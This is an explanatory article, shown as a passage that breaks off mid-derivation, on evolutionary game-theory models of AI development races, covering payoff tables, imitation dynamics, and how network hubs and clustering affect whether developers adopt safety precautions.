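# Unequal connections and unequal capabilities among developers in evolutionary models of the AI race

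## How evolutionary models describe an AI race

An AI race is a competition in which companies, laboratories or states try to be first to reach some goal in artificial intelligence, and so have a reason to skimp on safety. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, a popular account by some of the researchers who model such races, reports hundreds of them rather than one, with some research centres racing to build marketing tools and others to put AI into military hardware.

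Evolutionary models treat the developers in an AI race as a population in which strategies spread. They use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain contests between animals. Unlike classical game theory, it does not assume that players work out their best move. As Han (2023) explains in *Evolutionary game theory*, a strategy's payoff counts as its fitness, so strategies that earn more become more common, and what a strategy earns depends on what everyone else is doing. Among firms, strategies spread through imitation of successful rivals rather than through reproduction. Researchers use the models to study whether this imitation makes safe or unsafe development common.

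In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) turned that question into a game small enough to solve with pen and paper. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, and later work on unequal developers builds on it.

### The game and its payoffs

Two developers race to complete $W$ development steps. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, and if both finish together, they split it. In every round they also earn a total of $b$ from the market for intermediate products, which they divide in proportion to their speed. A developer who takes safety precautions pays a cost $c$ each round and moves at speed 1, finishing in $W$ rounds. A developer who skips them avoids that cost and moves at speed $s > 1$, so it needs only $W/s$ rounds.

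A developer that skips precautions faces two risks. The first is being found out, which happens with probability $p_{fo}$ in each round. Customers then stay away, so the developer earns nothing from that round's market and a safe rival takes the whole of $b$. The second and more serious risk is a disaster, after which the developer loses all its gains, including the prize. A developer that always skips precautions faces a disaster with probability $p_r$, and one that skips them half the time faces half that probability.

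In the basic version, each developer follows one of two fixed strategies, always safe or always unsafe. Han and colleagues also studied a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's choice from the previous round. This strategy affects the results for long races but not for short ones. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out to show the effect of network structure more clearly.

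The table gives a developer's average payoff per round in each of the four possible pairings with a rival. Here $m$ is the developer's market income per round, net of safety costs. The numbers come from one worked example, with $c = 1$, $b = 4$, $B = 10{,}000$, $W = 100$, $s = 1.5$, $p_{fo} = 0.5$ and $p_r = 0.5$.

| Developer | Rival | Market income per round, $m$ | Average payoff per round | Worked case |
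|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | $b/2 - c = 1$ | $B/(2W) + m$ | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | $(1-p_{fo})\,b/(s+1) + p_{fo}\,b - c = 1.8$ | $m$ | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | $(1-p_{fo})\,sb/(s+1) = 1.2$ | $(1-p_r)(sB/W + m)$ | 75.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | $(1-p_{fo}^2)\,b/2 = 1.5$ | $(1-p_r)(sB/(2W) + m)$ | 38.25 |

Two safe developers take 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 a round, or 50 each, and the market adds 1. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which makes it worth 150 a round. The market adds 1.2, and an even chance of disaster halves the total to 75.6. The safe loser keeps only its market income of 1.8. (Half the time its rival's shortcuts come to light and it has the market to itself, which is why it earns slightly more per round from customers than it would against a safe rival.)

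When two unsafe developers compete, each escapes detection with probability $1-p_{fo}$. A developer that escapes earns $b/2$ if its rival also escapes and the full $b$ if the rival is caught. Each developer's expected market income is therefore $(1-p_{fo})[(1-p_{fo})\,b/2 + p_{fo}\,b]$, which simplifies to the $(1-p_{fo}^2)\,b/2$ in the table.

Going unsafe raises a developer's payoff from 51 to 75.6 if its rival is safe, and from 1.8 to 38.25 if its rival is unsafe. Each developer therefore does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. Both skip them and earn 38.25 each, but they would have earned 51 each if both had stayed safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

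Han and colleagues average payoffs per round, so a prize won after 67 rounds counts for about 50% more than the same prize won after 100. This makes two unsafe developers look better off than two safe ones because they finish sooner. Both pairs win the same prize, however, and the added risk of disaster can only lower the unsafe pair's total payoff. Averaging per round is reasonable if a developer goes straight on to the next race, or if society gains from having the technology sooner. But the claim that unsafe development is sometimes best for everyone in a short race depends on this choice.

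### How a strategy spreads

The two-player game becomes an evolutionary model once many developers play it and copy one another. Han and colleagues used a population of 100. It was well-mixed, meaning that everyone interacts equally with everyone else. At each step some developer A compares its average payoff $f_A$ with the payoff $f_B$ of another developer B, picked at random, and adopts B's strategy with probability

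$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta(f_A - f_B))}.$$

If developers A and B do equally well, A copies B with probability one half. This probability rises toward 1 as B does better relative to A. The parameter $\beta$, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly developers respond to a difference in success. At $\beta = 0$ they ignore payoffs and copy with probability one half, while at very high values they nearly always copy a more successful developer and almost never copy a less successful one. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random, so neither strategy disappears permanently.

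If half the 100 developers are safe and half unsafe, the payoffs of the worked case give a safe developer an average of about 26 and an unsafe one about 57. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for most of Han and colleagues' main results, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with a probability of about 96 per cent. At $\beta = 0.01$ the probability is 58 per cent, so developers still tend to become unsafe, but with much more randomness. Everybody's payoff falls as unsafe development spreads, but nobody has a reason to switch back, because a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns only 1.8.

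Whether this happens depends mostly on the disaster probability, and two thresholds sort the cases. One marks where safety becomes best for the population as a whole, which is where two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones:

$$\frac{B}{2W} + m_{SS} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + m_{UU}\right).$$

The subscripts on $m$ give the developer's strategy and then the rival's. When the prize is much larger than market income, both $m$ terms are negligible. Dividing the remaining terms by $B/(2W)$ gives $1 > (1-p_r)s$, or $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. With $s = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.33.

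The other threshold marks where imitation begins to favour safety. In a large population this comes down to asking which strategy earns more when half the developers follow each, and the answer requires adding up the two payoffs of each strategy:

$$\frac{B}{2W} + m_{SS} + m_{SU} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W} + m_{US} + m_{UU}\right).$$

Again only the prize matters. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. That totals three halves, and it collects them $s$ times as fast as a safe developer, whose total is one half. The condition simplifies to $1 > 3s(1-p_r)$, or $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$, which is 0.78 when $s = 1.5$.

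In the dilemma region, where $p_r$ is between 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would do better if all developers were safe, but unsafe development still spreads. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also gives the population the highest payoff. Above 0.78, the risk is so high that developers choose safety without outside pressure. Han and colleagues' calculations for the population of 100 match the algebra. At $s = 1.5$, unsafe development dominates when $p_r$ is 0.6, and the safe and conditional strategies dominate when it is 0.9.

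The dilemma weakens as $p_r$ rises within the region. At $p_r = 0.5$, a developer facing a safe rival does better by being unsafe. Once $p_r$ passes about two thirds, it expects less from being unsafe than the 51 it would get by staying safe, so a wholly safe population could resist unsafe developers. Such a population is still hard to reach, because unsafe development remains the better reply to an unsafe rival and still wins when the population splits evenly. Near the top of the region, the obstacle to safety is therefore distrust of rivals more than temptation to exploit them, and fairly modest changes in who meets whom might be enough to shift the population to safe development.

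The dilemma region widens as more developers join the race. Han and colleagues extended the game to $N$ developers and found that the lower threshold stays the same while the upper one rises to $1 - 1/(N H_N s)$, where $H_N$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. With two developers, the denominator is the familiar $3s$. With five, the dilemma region runs from 0.33 to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

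### When the prize is far away

All of this applies to what Han and colleagues call the early regime, in which the prize is near and dominates payoffs. In the worked example, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with 4 from the market. In the late regime, the prize is so distant that developers depend on their income from each round. If the race lasts a million rounds instead of 100, the same prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round. Speed then hardly matters, while the cost of precautions and the chance of detection matter a great deal.

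The reverse problem can also arise, in which safety spreads even though the population would earn more without it. If $W$ is one million and the disaster probability falls to 0.2, with the other numbers of the worked case unchanged, two safe developers earn 1.01 each and two unsafe ones earn 1.21 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns only 0.97, less than the 1.01 it would earn by being safe, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.80, more than the 1.21 it would earn by being unsafe. Safety is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so it spreads, and everyone earns less than if all had skipped precautions. This happens because half the time the unsafe developer's shortcuts are detected and its safe rival takes over its market, which benefits the safe developer but not the pair as a whole.

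Han and colleagues conclude that in the late regime risk-taking, rather than compliance, may need encouragement. This holds only for part of the late regime and depends on the detection probability. With these market figures and no detection, safety would be best for all once $p_r$ exceeds 0.5, but two-strategy imitation would favour it only above 0.64. Between those values too little caution spreads, as in a short race. The problem becomes too much caution once the detection probability passes roughly 0.18. In the early regime detection has little effect, and *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a 2021 follow-up, omits it because the other quantities suffice at the time-scale studied there.

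A regulator using the model would therefore need to know how distant the prize is before deciding which behaviour to encourage. Han (2023) adds that early in a technology's life, when the choice of rules matters most, estimates of the risk and of the gain from taking it are usually missing.

### Who bears the disaster

In the basic game, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. The safe rival loses nothing, and the model leaves out people outside the race. Later versions keep this assumption of private risk, including the race that pairs of people played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) and the one that language models played in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

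This assumption looks like a poor fit for the disasters that people fear from AI, so Han and colleagues tested how much their results depend on it by letting a disaster also destroy a fraction $\gamma$ of the safe rival's payoff. In the early regime the thresholds do not move, because the safe loser has little to lose compared with the prize. In the worked case it has only 1.8, so even at $\gamma = 1$ its expected payoff drops by just 0.9. In the late regime sharing the damage makes unsafe development more common, since a careful developer no longer escapes the consequences of its rival's carelessness. This narrows the band in which too much caution spreads.

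Even at $\gamma = 1$, the check includes only losses to the two contestants, and "best for all" still means the highest average payoff among developers. Counting harm to the public would lower the disaster probability at which safety becomes the better collective outcome to below $1 - 1/s$. Developers' behaviour would not change, because the payoffs they compare exclude losses to outsiders. The early dilemma region would therefore extend to lower disaster probabilities, and Han and colleagues' reason for encouraging risk-taking would no longer hold in some of the late cases.

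### Unequal links and unequal capability

Each developer in the population of 100 competes with all 99 others, and all have the same abilities. Real developers differ in both their rivals and their abilities, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

Developers are unequally connected when some have more rivals than others. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that many companies compete in several markets while others compete in only a few. They represent this as a network in which linked developers race against each other and can copy each other. For example, in a network of six developers, A could be linked to all the others, B and C also to each other, and D, E and F only to A. A developer's degree is its number of links, so A has degree 5, B and C have degree 2, and D, E and F have degree 1. The average is 2. A is the hub, a developer with far more links than average, so more developers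 compete with it and can copy it.

Clustering is how often two neighbours of the same developer are also linked to each other. A's five neighbours form ten possible pairs, and only B and C are linked, so clustering around A is 10%. B's only two neighbours, A and C, are linked, so clustering around B is 100%. Triangles such as A, B and C raise clustering.

Six developers are too few to show a scale-free network, in which most members have few links and a few have very many. In the networks of Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020, preprint of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*), the number of developers with a given number of links follows a power law. It falls with roughly the cube of the number of links, so developers with 20 links are about an eighth as common as those with 10. Such networks form when newcomers tend to link to members who already have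 many links. For its analysis, the preprint defines a hub as a developer with at least one third as many links as the best-connected developer. If the best-connected developer had 90 links, any developer with 30 or more would be a hub. Simulations on these networks test whether the dilemma region shrinks when hubs are present.

Developers are unequal in capability when some are better at building AI than others, and the capability gap is how far the leading developer is ahead of the next one. A trailing developer is one behind the leader in capability, however many links it has. In the six-developer example, D has only one rival but could still have the most advanced system, with A, the hub, years behind. In the basic game, both developers start from the same point, need the same $W$ rounds and reach the same speed if they skip precautions, so one can pull ahead only by being less careful.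 Models with leaders and followers add a capability gap by giving some developers a head start or greater ability.

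## How network structure lets cooperation survive

Biologists and physicists studied how cooperation could survive among players who copy whoever does best long before anyone modelled AI races on networks. In their models, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others and a defector does not, so cooperators correspond roughly to safe developers in the AI race and defectors to unsafe ones. In a well-mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma, defectors always get higher payoffs and cooperators die out. On a network, where each player meets only its neighbours, cooperators sometimes survive and sometimes take over. They can do so by forming groups whose members mostly meet one another, or by occupying the hubs. These two effects depend on different assumptions, and a network can have one without the other.

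### Groups of cooperators

Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated the effect of grouping in 1992, using a square grid with one player in each cell. In a similar set-up in the textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics*, each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours, then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and those eight, with nothing left to chance after the start. Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in constantly shifting patterns, even though the players had no memory or reputations.

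Some arithmetic at the edge of a group shows how this is possible. Let two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $T$ (the temptation to defect) and the cooperator earns $S$ (the sucker's payoff). Now picture a straight border with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns $5 + 3S$. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns $3T$. Border defectors switch to cooperation if $5 + 3S > 3T$, that is, if

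$$T < S + \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

With $T = 1.5$ and $S = 0$, a cooperator at the border earns 5 and a defector there earns 4.5, so the group of cooperators grows. Cooperators one row further back earn 8, so those at the border have a more successful neighbor to copy than any defector. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, cooperators would die out.

EvoLudo, a collection of online tutorials on evolutionary games, gives the same inequality as the approximate condition for groups of cooperators to survive, and adds that noise tends to shrink the range in which they do. Groups are also vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges, where cooperators have fewer cooperating neighbors. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) compared grids with well-mixed populations and found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for "a small but important parameter range".

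Theorists call this spatial reciprocity on a grid and network reciprocity on networks in general. Cooperation survives because cooperators interact mostly with other cooperators. Cooperators can form such groups even on a ring where everyone has one neighbour on each side, which has no clustering in the sense of linked triangles.

### The benefit-cost rule

How valuable does cooperation have to be before grouping can sustain it? Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, answered this for a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ for each of its neighbours and each neighbour receives a benefit $b$. If everyone has $k$ neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

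$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

With four neighbours each, help that costs the giver 1 has to be worth more than 4 to the receiver.

The result depends on how strategies spread. At each step a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Biologists call this death-birth updating, but *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that it also describes social learning, in which a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring more successful neighbours. Fitness is $1 - w + wP$, where $P$ is the player's total payoff and $w$ is small. A small $w$, called weak selection, means that the game is one of many influences on success, so players copy their neighbours nearly at random, with a slight preference for those with higher payoffs.

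To see where the rule comes from, take a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Each has $k-1$ other neighbours. Write $q_{C|C}$ for the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates and $q_{C|D}$ for the probability that a defector's neighbour does. Leaving out help received from the contested place, which is the same for both, their payoffs are

$$P_C = b(k-1)\,q_{C|C} - ck, \qquad P_D = b(k-1)\,q_{C|D}.$$

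What remains is to find how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has. When a cooperator's strategy moves into a place that a defector held, it creates one cooperating pair with the neighbour it came from, plus an average of $(k-1)\,q_{C|D}$ pairs with the other neighbours. When a defector's strategy moves into a cooperator's place, it destroys $(k-1)\,q_{C|C}$ cooperating pairs. Under weak selection the two events are almost equally common, so the number of cooperating pairs settles where gains match losses:

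$$1 + (k-1)\,q_{C|D} = (k-1)\,q_{C|C}.$$

On average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour provides a benefit of $b$, while helping all $k$ neighbours costs $ck$, so $P_C - P_D = b - ck$, which is positive when $b/c > k$. Adding links raises the cost of cooperating, but the cooperator still has only one extra cooperating neighbour. Sparse networks therefore favour cooperation, and a well-mixed population, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, is the worst case.

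"Selection favours cooperation" here means only that a lone cooperator among defectors converts the whole population with a probability above $1/N$, where $N$ is the population size, and that a lone defector among cooperators does so with a probability below $1/N$. A strategy with no effect on payoffs would take over with probability exactly $1/N$. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator meets the first condition if it takes over in slightly more than 1% of attempts. Meeting both conditions shows the direction of selection but doesn't mean that cooperation will be common.

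The derivation also assumes a population much larger than $k$ and a network without closed loops. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulation runs per setting at $w = 0.01$, on rings, grids, random networks and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 players, with average degrees from 2 to 10. In these finite populations $b/c > k$ was necessary but not quite sufficient, though it came closer to being sufficient with 500 players than with 100. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later gave a rigorous proof for large networks in which everyone has the same degree. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) shows that on such networks the threshold stays close to $k$ regardless of how many cooperators there are at the start or where they sit. On very small networks, which may better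 represent an industry with a handful of leading firms, placement can decide the outcome.

The copying rule matters more than any of these conditions. If a player can also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own success, the threshold rises to $k + 2$. Under some other rules, selection never favours cooperation.

The payoffs of the AI race do not reduce to a single $b$ and $c$, but Ohtsuki and colleagues also derived a condition for any game with two strategies. Under that condition, if the prize dominates payoffs, the upper limit of the dilemma region is $p_r = 1 - (k+1)/((3k-1)s)$. With $s = 1.5$ and four rivals per developer ($k = 4$), the limit is about 0.70, compared with 0.78 in a large well-mixed population.

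### Why unequal degree can matter more

The benefit-cost rule has no term for hubs. Ohtsuki and colleagues used the average degree for $k$ on networks where degrees differ, and the rule fitted scale-free networks only slightly less well than random ones. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco had meanwhile begun to argue that differences in degree have a large effect of their own. In *Graph topology plays a determinant role in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco (2005) reported an "overwhelming dominance of cooperation" on scale-free networks that grow as newcomers join.

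The fullest simulations are those of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*. They placed 10,000 players on networks with an average degree of 4 and made half of them cooperators at random. In each generation every player plays once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Each player $x$ then picks a random neighbour $y$ and, only if $y$ earned more, copies it with probability

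$$\frac{P_y - P_x}{k_{>}\,\bigl[\max(T,1) - \min(S,0)\bigr]},$$

where $k_{>}$ is the larger of the two players' degrees. The denominator is there to keep the probability from exceeding 1. Santos and colleagues let each simulation settle for 10,000 generations, measured the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and averaged 100 simulations for every combination of $T$ (from 0 to 2) and $S$ (from −1 to 1).

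How well cooperators do differs a great deal between networks. In the well-mixed population, cooperators vanish throughout the prisoner's dilemma, where $T > 1$ and $S < 0$. On networks with mildly unequal degrees, they survive in part of that region. Cooperators and defectors coexist in a larger part of it on scale-free networks with randomly shuffled links. On scale-free networks that keep the links formed as they grew, cooperators dominate defectors for every $T$ above 1 that the simulations covered, provided that $S$ is not too far below zero.

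The last two networks have the same degree distribution and differ only in who links to whom. As a network grows, its oldest members become the best connected and link directly to each other. Shuffling breaks up those links between hubs. Inequality of degree therefore explains only part of the result, and whether the hubs are neighbours explains much of the rest.

Losses from being exploited (negative $S$) remained the greater threat to cooperation on all these networks. This limits how far the result applies to AI. When the payoffs of an early race are rescaled so that two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0 each, any race that is a strict prisoner's dilemma has $S$ below −1, which is outside the range Santos and colleagues explored.

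### The hub mechanism, step by step

Having more neighbours does not by itself favour cooperators. When $S = 0$ and $T = 1.8$, a cooperator with ten neighbours, two of them defectors, earns 8, while a defector with four neighbours, two of them defectors, earns 3.6. But a defector in the same position as the cooperator would earn 14.4. Cooperating and defecting hubs can both earn high payoffs, and the difference between them appears only once their neighbours start to copy them.

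This is clearest in a star, a network of one hub and ten leaves that link only to the hub. With $T = 1.8$ and $S = 0$, the game is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, in which a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects.

| Hub | Leaves | Hub's payoff | Payoff of each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | All cooperate | 18 | 0 |
| Defects | All defect | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Five cooperate, five defect | 5 | 1 if cooperating, 1.8 if defecting |
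| Cooperates | All cooperate | 10 | 1 |

When a defecting hub is surrounded by ten cooperating leaves, the hub earns 18 and the leaves earn nothing. Under the copying rule of Santos and colleagues, each leaf switches to defection with probability $18/(10 \times 1.8) = 1$, so all ten defect in the next generation. Because the leaves have copied the hub's successful strategy, the hub has no cooperators left to exploit and its payoff falls from 18 to 0.

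A cooperating hub with five cooperating leaves earns 5. None of its neighbours earns more, so it keeps cooperating. Each defecting leaf earns 1.8 and copies the hub with a probability of about 18 per cent per generation, or $(5 - 1.8)/18$. Every leaf that switches raises the hub's payoff by 1, which makes the next switch more likely. When only one defecting leaf remains, the hub earns 9 and the probability is 40 per cent. Once every leaf cooperates, the hub earns 10. If a leaf later defects, it earns 1.8 while the hub earns 9, so it eventually copies the hub and cooperates again.

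The mechanism needs some cooperators at the start. A cooperating hub with only one cooperating leaf earns 1, less than the 1.8 each defecting leaf earns, so it may copy one of them. Santos and colleagues started every simulation with half the population cooperating, so most of their hubs began with enough cooperating neighbors.

Cooperation spreads further when hubs link to one another. Suppose a defecting hub has ten neighbours, of which eight are leaves that have copied its defection and two are cooperating hubs whose other neighbours all cooperate. The defecting hub earns $2 \times 1.8 = 3.6$, while the cooperating hubs, with ten neighbours each, earn 9. In each generation, the defecting hub has a one in five chance of comparing itself with one of them, and if it does, it switches with probability $(9 - 3.6)/18$, or 30 per cent. Neither cooperating hub will copy the defector, because it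 earns less than they do. After switching, the hub earns 2 from the other hubs, slightly more than the 1.8 each defecting leaf earns. It therefore keeps cooperating, and its leaves begin to follow, slowly at first and then faster as its payoff rises.

With only one cooperating hub next to it, the newly converted hub would earn 1, less than its leaves, and could start defecting again. Direct links between hubs therefore both spread cooperation from one neighbourhood to the next and support a hub while its own neighbours still defect. This fits the stronger cooperation that Santos and colleagues found when they left those links in place.

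The hub mechanism gives a population a tipping point. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found that when everyone has the same number of connections, a prisoner's dilemma between neighbours leads cooperators and defectors to coexist in the population as a whole. When some members have more connections than others, the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, in which each strategy does better the more common it is. Unequal networks can therefore sustain much more cooperation than equal ones, but they can also lock in defection if too few members cooperate at the start.

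The same logic applies when people contribute to a shared project instead of helping one another in pairs. In the usual network version of this public goods game, each member organises a project with its neighbours and also joins the projects they organise, so a hub with ten neighbours takes part in eleven projects and a leaf, with one neighbour, takes part in two. Members split each project's proceeds equally. Simulations on scale-free networks show that cooperation increases when each cooperator contributes a fixed total, however many projects it joins.

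The star again suggests why. Suppose each cooperator spreads a total contribution of 1 over its projects, and each project doubles what its members put in. If everyone contributes, the hub nets about 5.8 and each leaf about 0.5. If the hub stops contributing, it nets about 5.9 at first, then nothing once the leaves have copied it. In the two-player game, defection raised the hub's payoff from 10 to 18 before the collapse. Here the hub gains almost nothing even in the short run, because it was putting very little into each project.

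In all these examples, a member's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs over its links, so a cooperating hub can earn 10 while its leaves earn 1. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (2014), averaging the payoffs instead can remove the advantage of unequal networks altogether.

### A threshold for any network

The benefit-cost rule is exact only for large networks with equal degrees. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), by Benjamin Allen and colleagues, whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2017, replaced it with a formula for any network, again under weak selection and death-birth updating. It works by tracing strategies backwards. If player A copied B, and B had earlier copied C, then A's strategy came from C. Any two players' strategies eventually trace back to a common source, and the more recent that source,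 the likelier the two players are to behave alike. Let $t_n$ be the average time back to the common source for two players who are $n$ random steps apart on the network. The critical ratio is then

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1}.$$

The steps describe the contest for an empty place. The two competitors are both neighbours of that place, so they are two steps apart. A cooperator's neighbours are one step away from it, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. The difference $t_3 - t_1$ measures how much more the cooperator's neighbours resemble it than its competitor's neighbours do. If the difference is zero, cooperators get no more help than defectors, and no benefit is large enough to make up for the cost.

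This is what happens on a single star, where the critical ratio is infinite. One step from a leaf leads to the hub, and so do three steps, so $t_3 = t_1$. When the hub's place is empty, the leaves compete for it. They all received the same help, because the hub is their only neighbour, but the defecting leaves avoided the cost of helping. When a leaf's place is empty, the hub fills it regardless of what the hub has earned.

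Cooperation can therefore never win under death-birth updating and weak selection on the star network used to explain the hub mechanism. The two results are compatible because they assume different copying rules. In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, a leaf copies the hub only if the hub earns more, so the hub's income decides whether its strategy spreads. Under death-birth updating, a leaf chosen to update copies the hub regardless of what the hub earns, so the hub's success does not increase its influence over its leaves.

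Links between hubs restore cooperation even here. Linking every hub to every other hub in a set of $m$ stars gives a critical ratio of $(3m-1)/(2m-2)$, which is 2.5 for two stars and 1.75 for five, and approaches 1.5 as the number of stars grows. The average degree is about 2 if each star has many leaves, so with four or more stars cooperation needs a lower ratio than the simple rule predicts. Connected hubs thus help cooperation in two quite different models of copying, though the results for an isolated hub differ.

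The general formula also covers links of unequal strength. Ohtsuki and colleagues had suggested that people with many acquaintances but few close ties might behave as if they had few neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* makes this precise for networks that satisfy a certain locality condition. The critical ratio for these networks is $1/\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is a weighted average, over all members, of the probability that a random step away from a member is immediately reversed. Each step is more likely to follow a stronger link. If every member has $k$ equal links, the probability of returning is $1/k$, so the critical ratio is $k$, as in the old rule.

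Suppose each member has 80 per cent of its interactions with one partner and splits the rest equally among ten others, and both sides of every link give it the same weight. The probability of returning is $0.8^2 + 10 \times 0.02^2 = 0.644$, so the critical ratio is about 1.6. With eleven links of equal strength, the critical ratio would be 11. Under these assumptions, strong pairwise ties favour cooperation the most, and counting a member's links can badly overstate its effective number of neighbours.

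## The case that unequal connections make an AI race safer

Hubs can help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but the AI race is a different game, and in a long race it isn't obvious which strategy is cooperative. Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled the race on networks to test whether hubs help there too. They concluded that a short race is considerably safer when developers have very unequal numbers of rivals, and that regulators would then have less to do. Their 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports* is still the main evidence for this view.

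### The networks

The simulations compare four populations.

| Population | Developers | Rivals per developer | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | 99 each | Complete |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 each | None |
| Barabási–Albert network | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | Low |
| Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network | 1,000 | 4 on average, very unequal | High |

The lattice is a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join up, so no developer sits at a border. The other two networks are scale-free and grow one developer at a time, with each newcomer bringing two links. In a Barabási–Albert network, newcomers prefer developers who already have many links. In a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This also favours well-connected developers, since one with 20 links is ten times as likely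 to be chosen as one with two. It also creates triangles, which produce the network's high clustering. Both scale-free networks have the same average degree and follow the same power law, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of clustering.

Every link is a separate two-player race with the payoffs of the basic model, and a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. Each run starts with a random mix of safe and unsafe developers. At each step, one developer compares itself with a random neighbour and copies it with the probability that Han and colleagues used, except that $\beta = 1$. In a short race, payoffs differ by tens or hundreds, so developers nearly always copy a neighbour who does better and almost never one who does worse. In a long race, payoffs are small, so copying is much noisier. If the neighbour earns 1 more, the developer copies it only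 73 per cent of the time.

Each developer on the scale-free networks got about 10,000 chances to copy a neighbour. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated 10 networks of each kind and ran 25 simulations on each, so each data point is an average of 250 runs. For short races ($W = 100$), they varied the disaster probability from 0 to 1 and the speed of unsafe development from 1 to 5. For long races ($W$ = one million), they kept the speed at 1.5 and varied the disaster and detection probabilities. The safety cost, market income and prize stayed at their values from the worked example.

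### Short races

The lattice made hardly any difference. A little safe development appeared just below the upper limit of the dilemma region, where the well-mixed population had none. A lattice where each developer has eight neighbours gave much the same result.

The payoffs in the worked example with a disaster probability of 0.65 suggest why. Where a straight border on the four-neighbour lattice separates safe developers from unsafe ones, a safe developer at the border has three safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour, and earns 154.8. An unsafe developer at the border earns about 133, so it may copy its safe neighbour. It then has three unsafe neighbours and one safe one, and its payoff drops to 56.4. All three unsafe neighbours earn more than that, and the two beside it now earn about 159 because they have a second safe rival to beat, so it will probably switch back. Safe developers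 do well inside a group, but the group grows only if a developer at its edge becomes safe and stays safe while most of its neighbours are unsafe. When races are short, that developer loses the prize in most of them.

Scale-free networks did much better, reducing unsafe development across a large part of the dilemma region, and the highly clustered networks reduced it further. For $s = 1.5$, the region covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. In sample runs in the supplement to Cimpeanu and colleagues' paper, unequal connections improved safety most at 0.65 and 0.78, and clustering made a clear difference at 0.5 and 0.65. Neither helped at the low-risk end of the region, where Cimpeanu and colleagues accept that regulators would still have to restrain developers.

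A hub with ten neighbours shows where the improvement comes from. (The figures are calculated from the model's payoffs, at a disaster probability of 0.5 unless stated otherwise, and assume for simplicity that most of the hub's neighbours have no other rivals.) As in the prisoner's dilemma, an unsafe hub loses out when its neighbours copy it. Its payoff falls from 756 when all ten are safe to 382.5 when all ten are unsafe. A safe hub needs only two safe neighbours before the rest start to copy it, and it earns 510 once all ten are safe.

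The difference between the safe hub's 510 and the unsafe hub's 382.5 matters when the two hubs are linked and one compares itself with the other. In the race between them, the unsafe hub collects another 75.6 and the safe hub collects 1.8. The safe hub still has the higher total, 511.8 against 458.1, so the unsafe hub copies it.

How risky must unsafe development be for this to happen? Suppose a safe and an unsafe developer are linked, and each has $n$ other neighbours who have all copied it. Ignoring market income, which is tiny in a short race, the safe developer earns half a prize from each of its $n$ safe neighbours and nothing from its unsafe rival. The unsafe developer earns half a prize from each of its $n$ unsafe neighbours and a whole prize from its safe rival, all multiplied by $s(1-p_r)$ for its speed and its risk. The safe developer therefore earns more when $n > (1-p_r)\,s\,(n+2)$,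 or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{n}{(n+2)\,s}.$$

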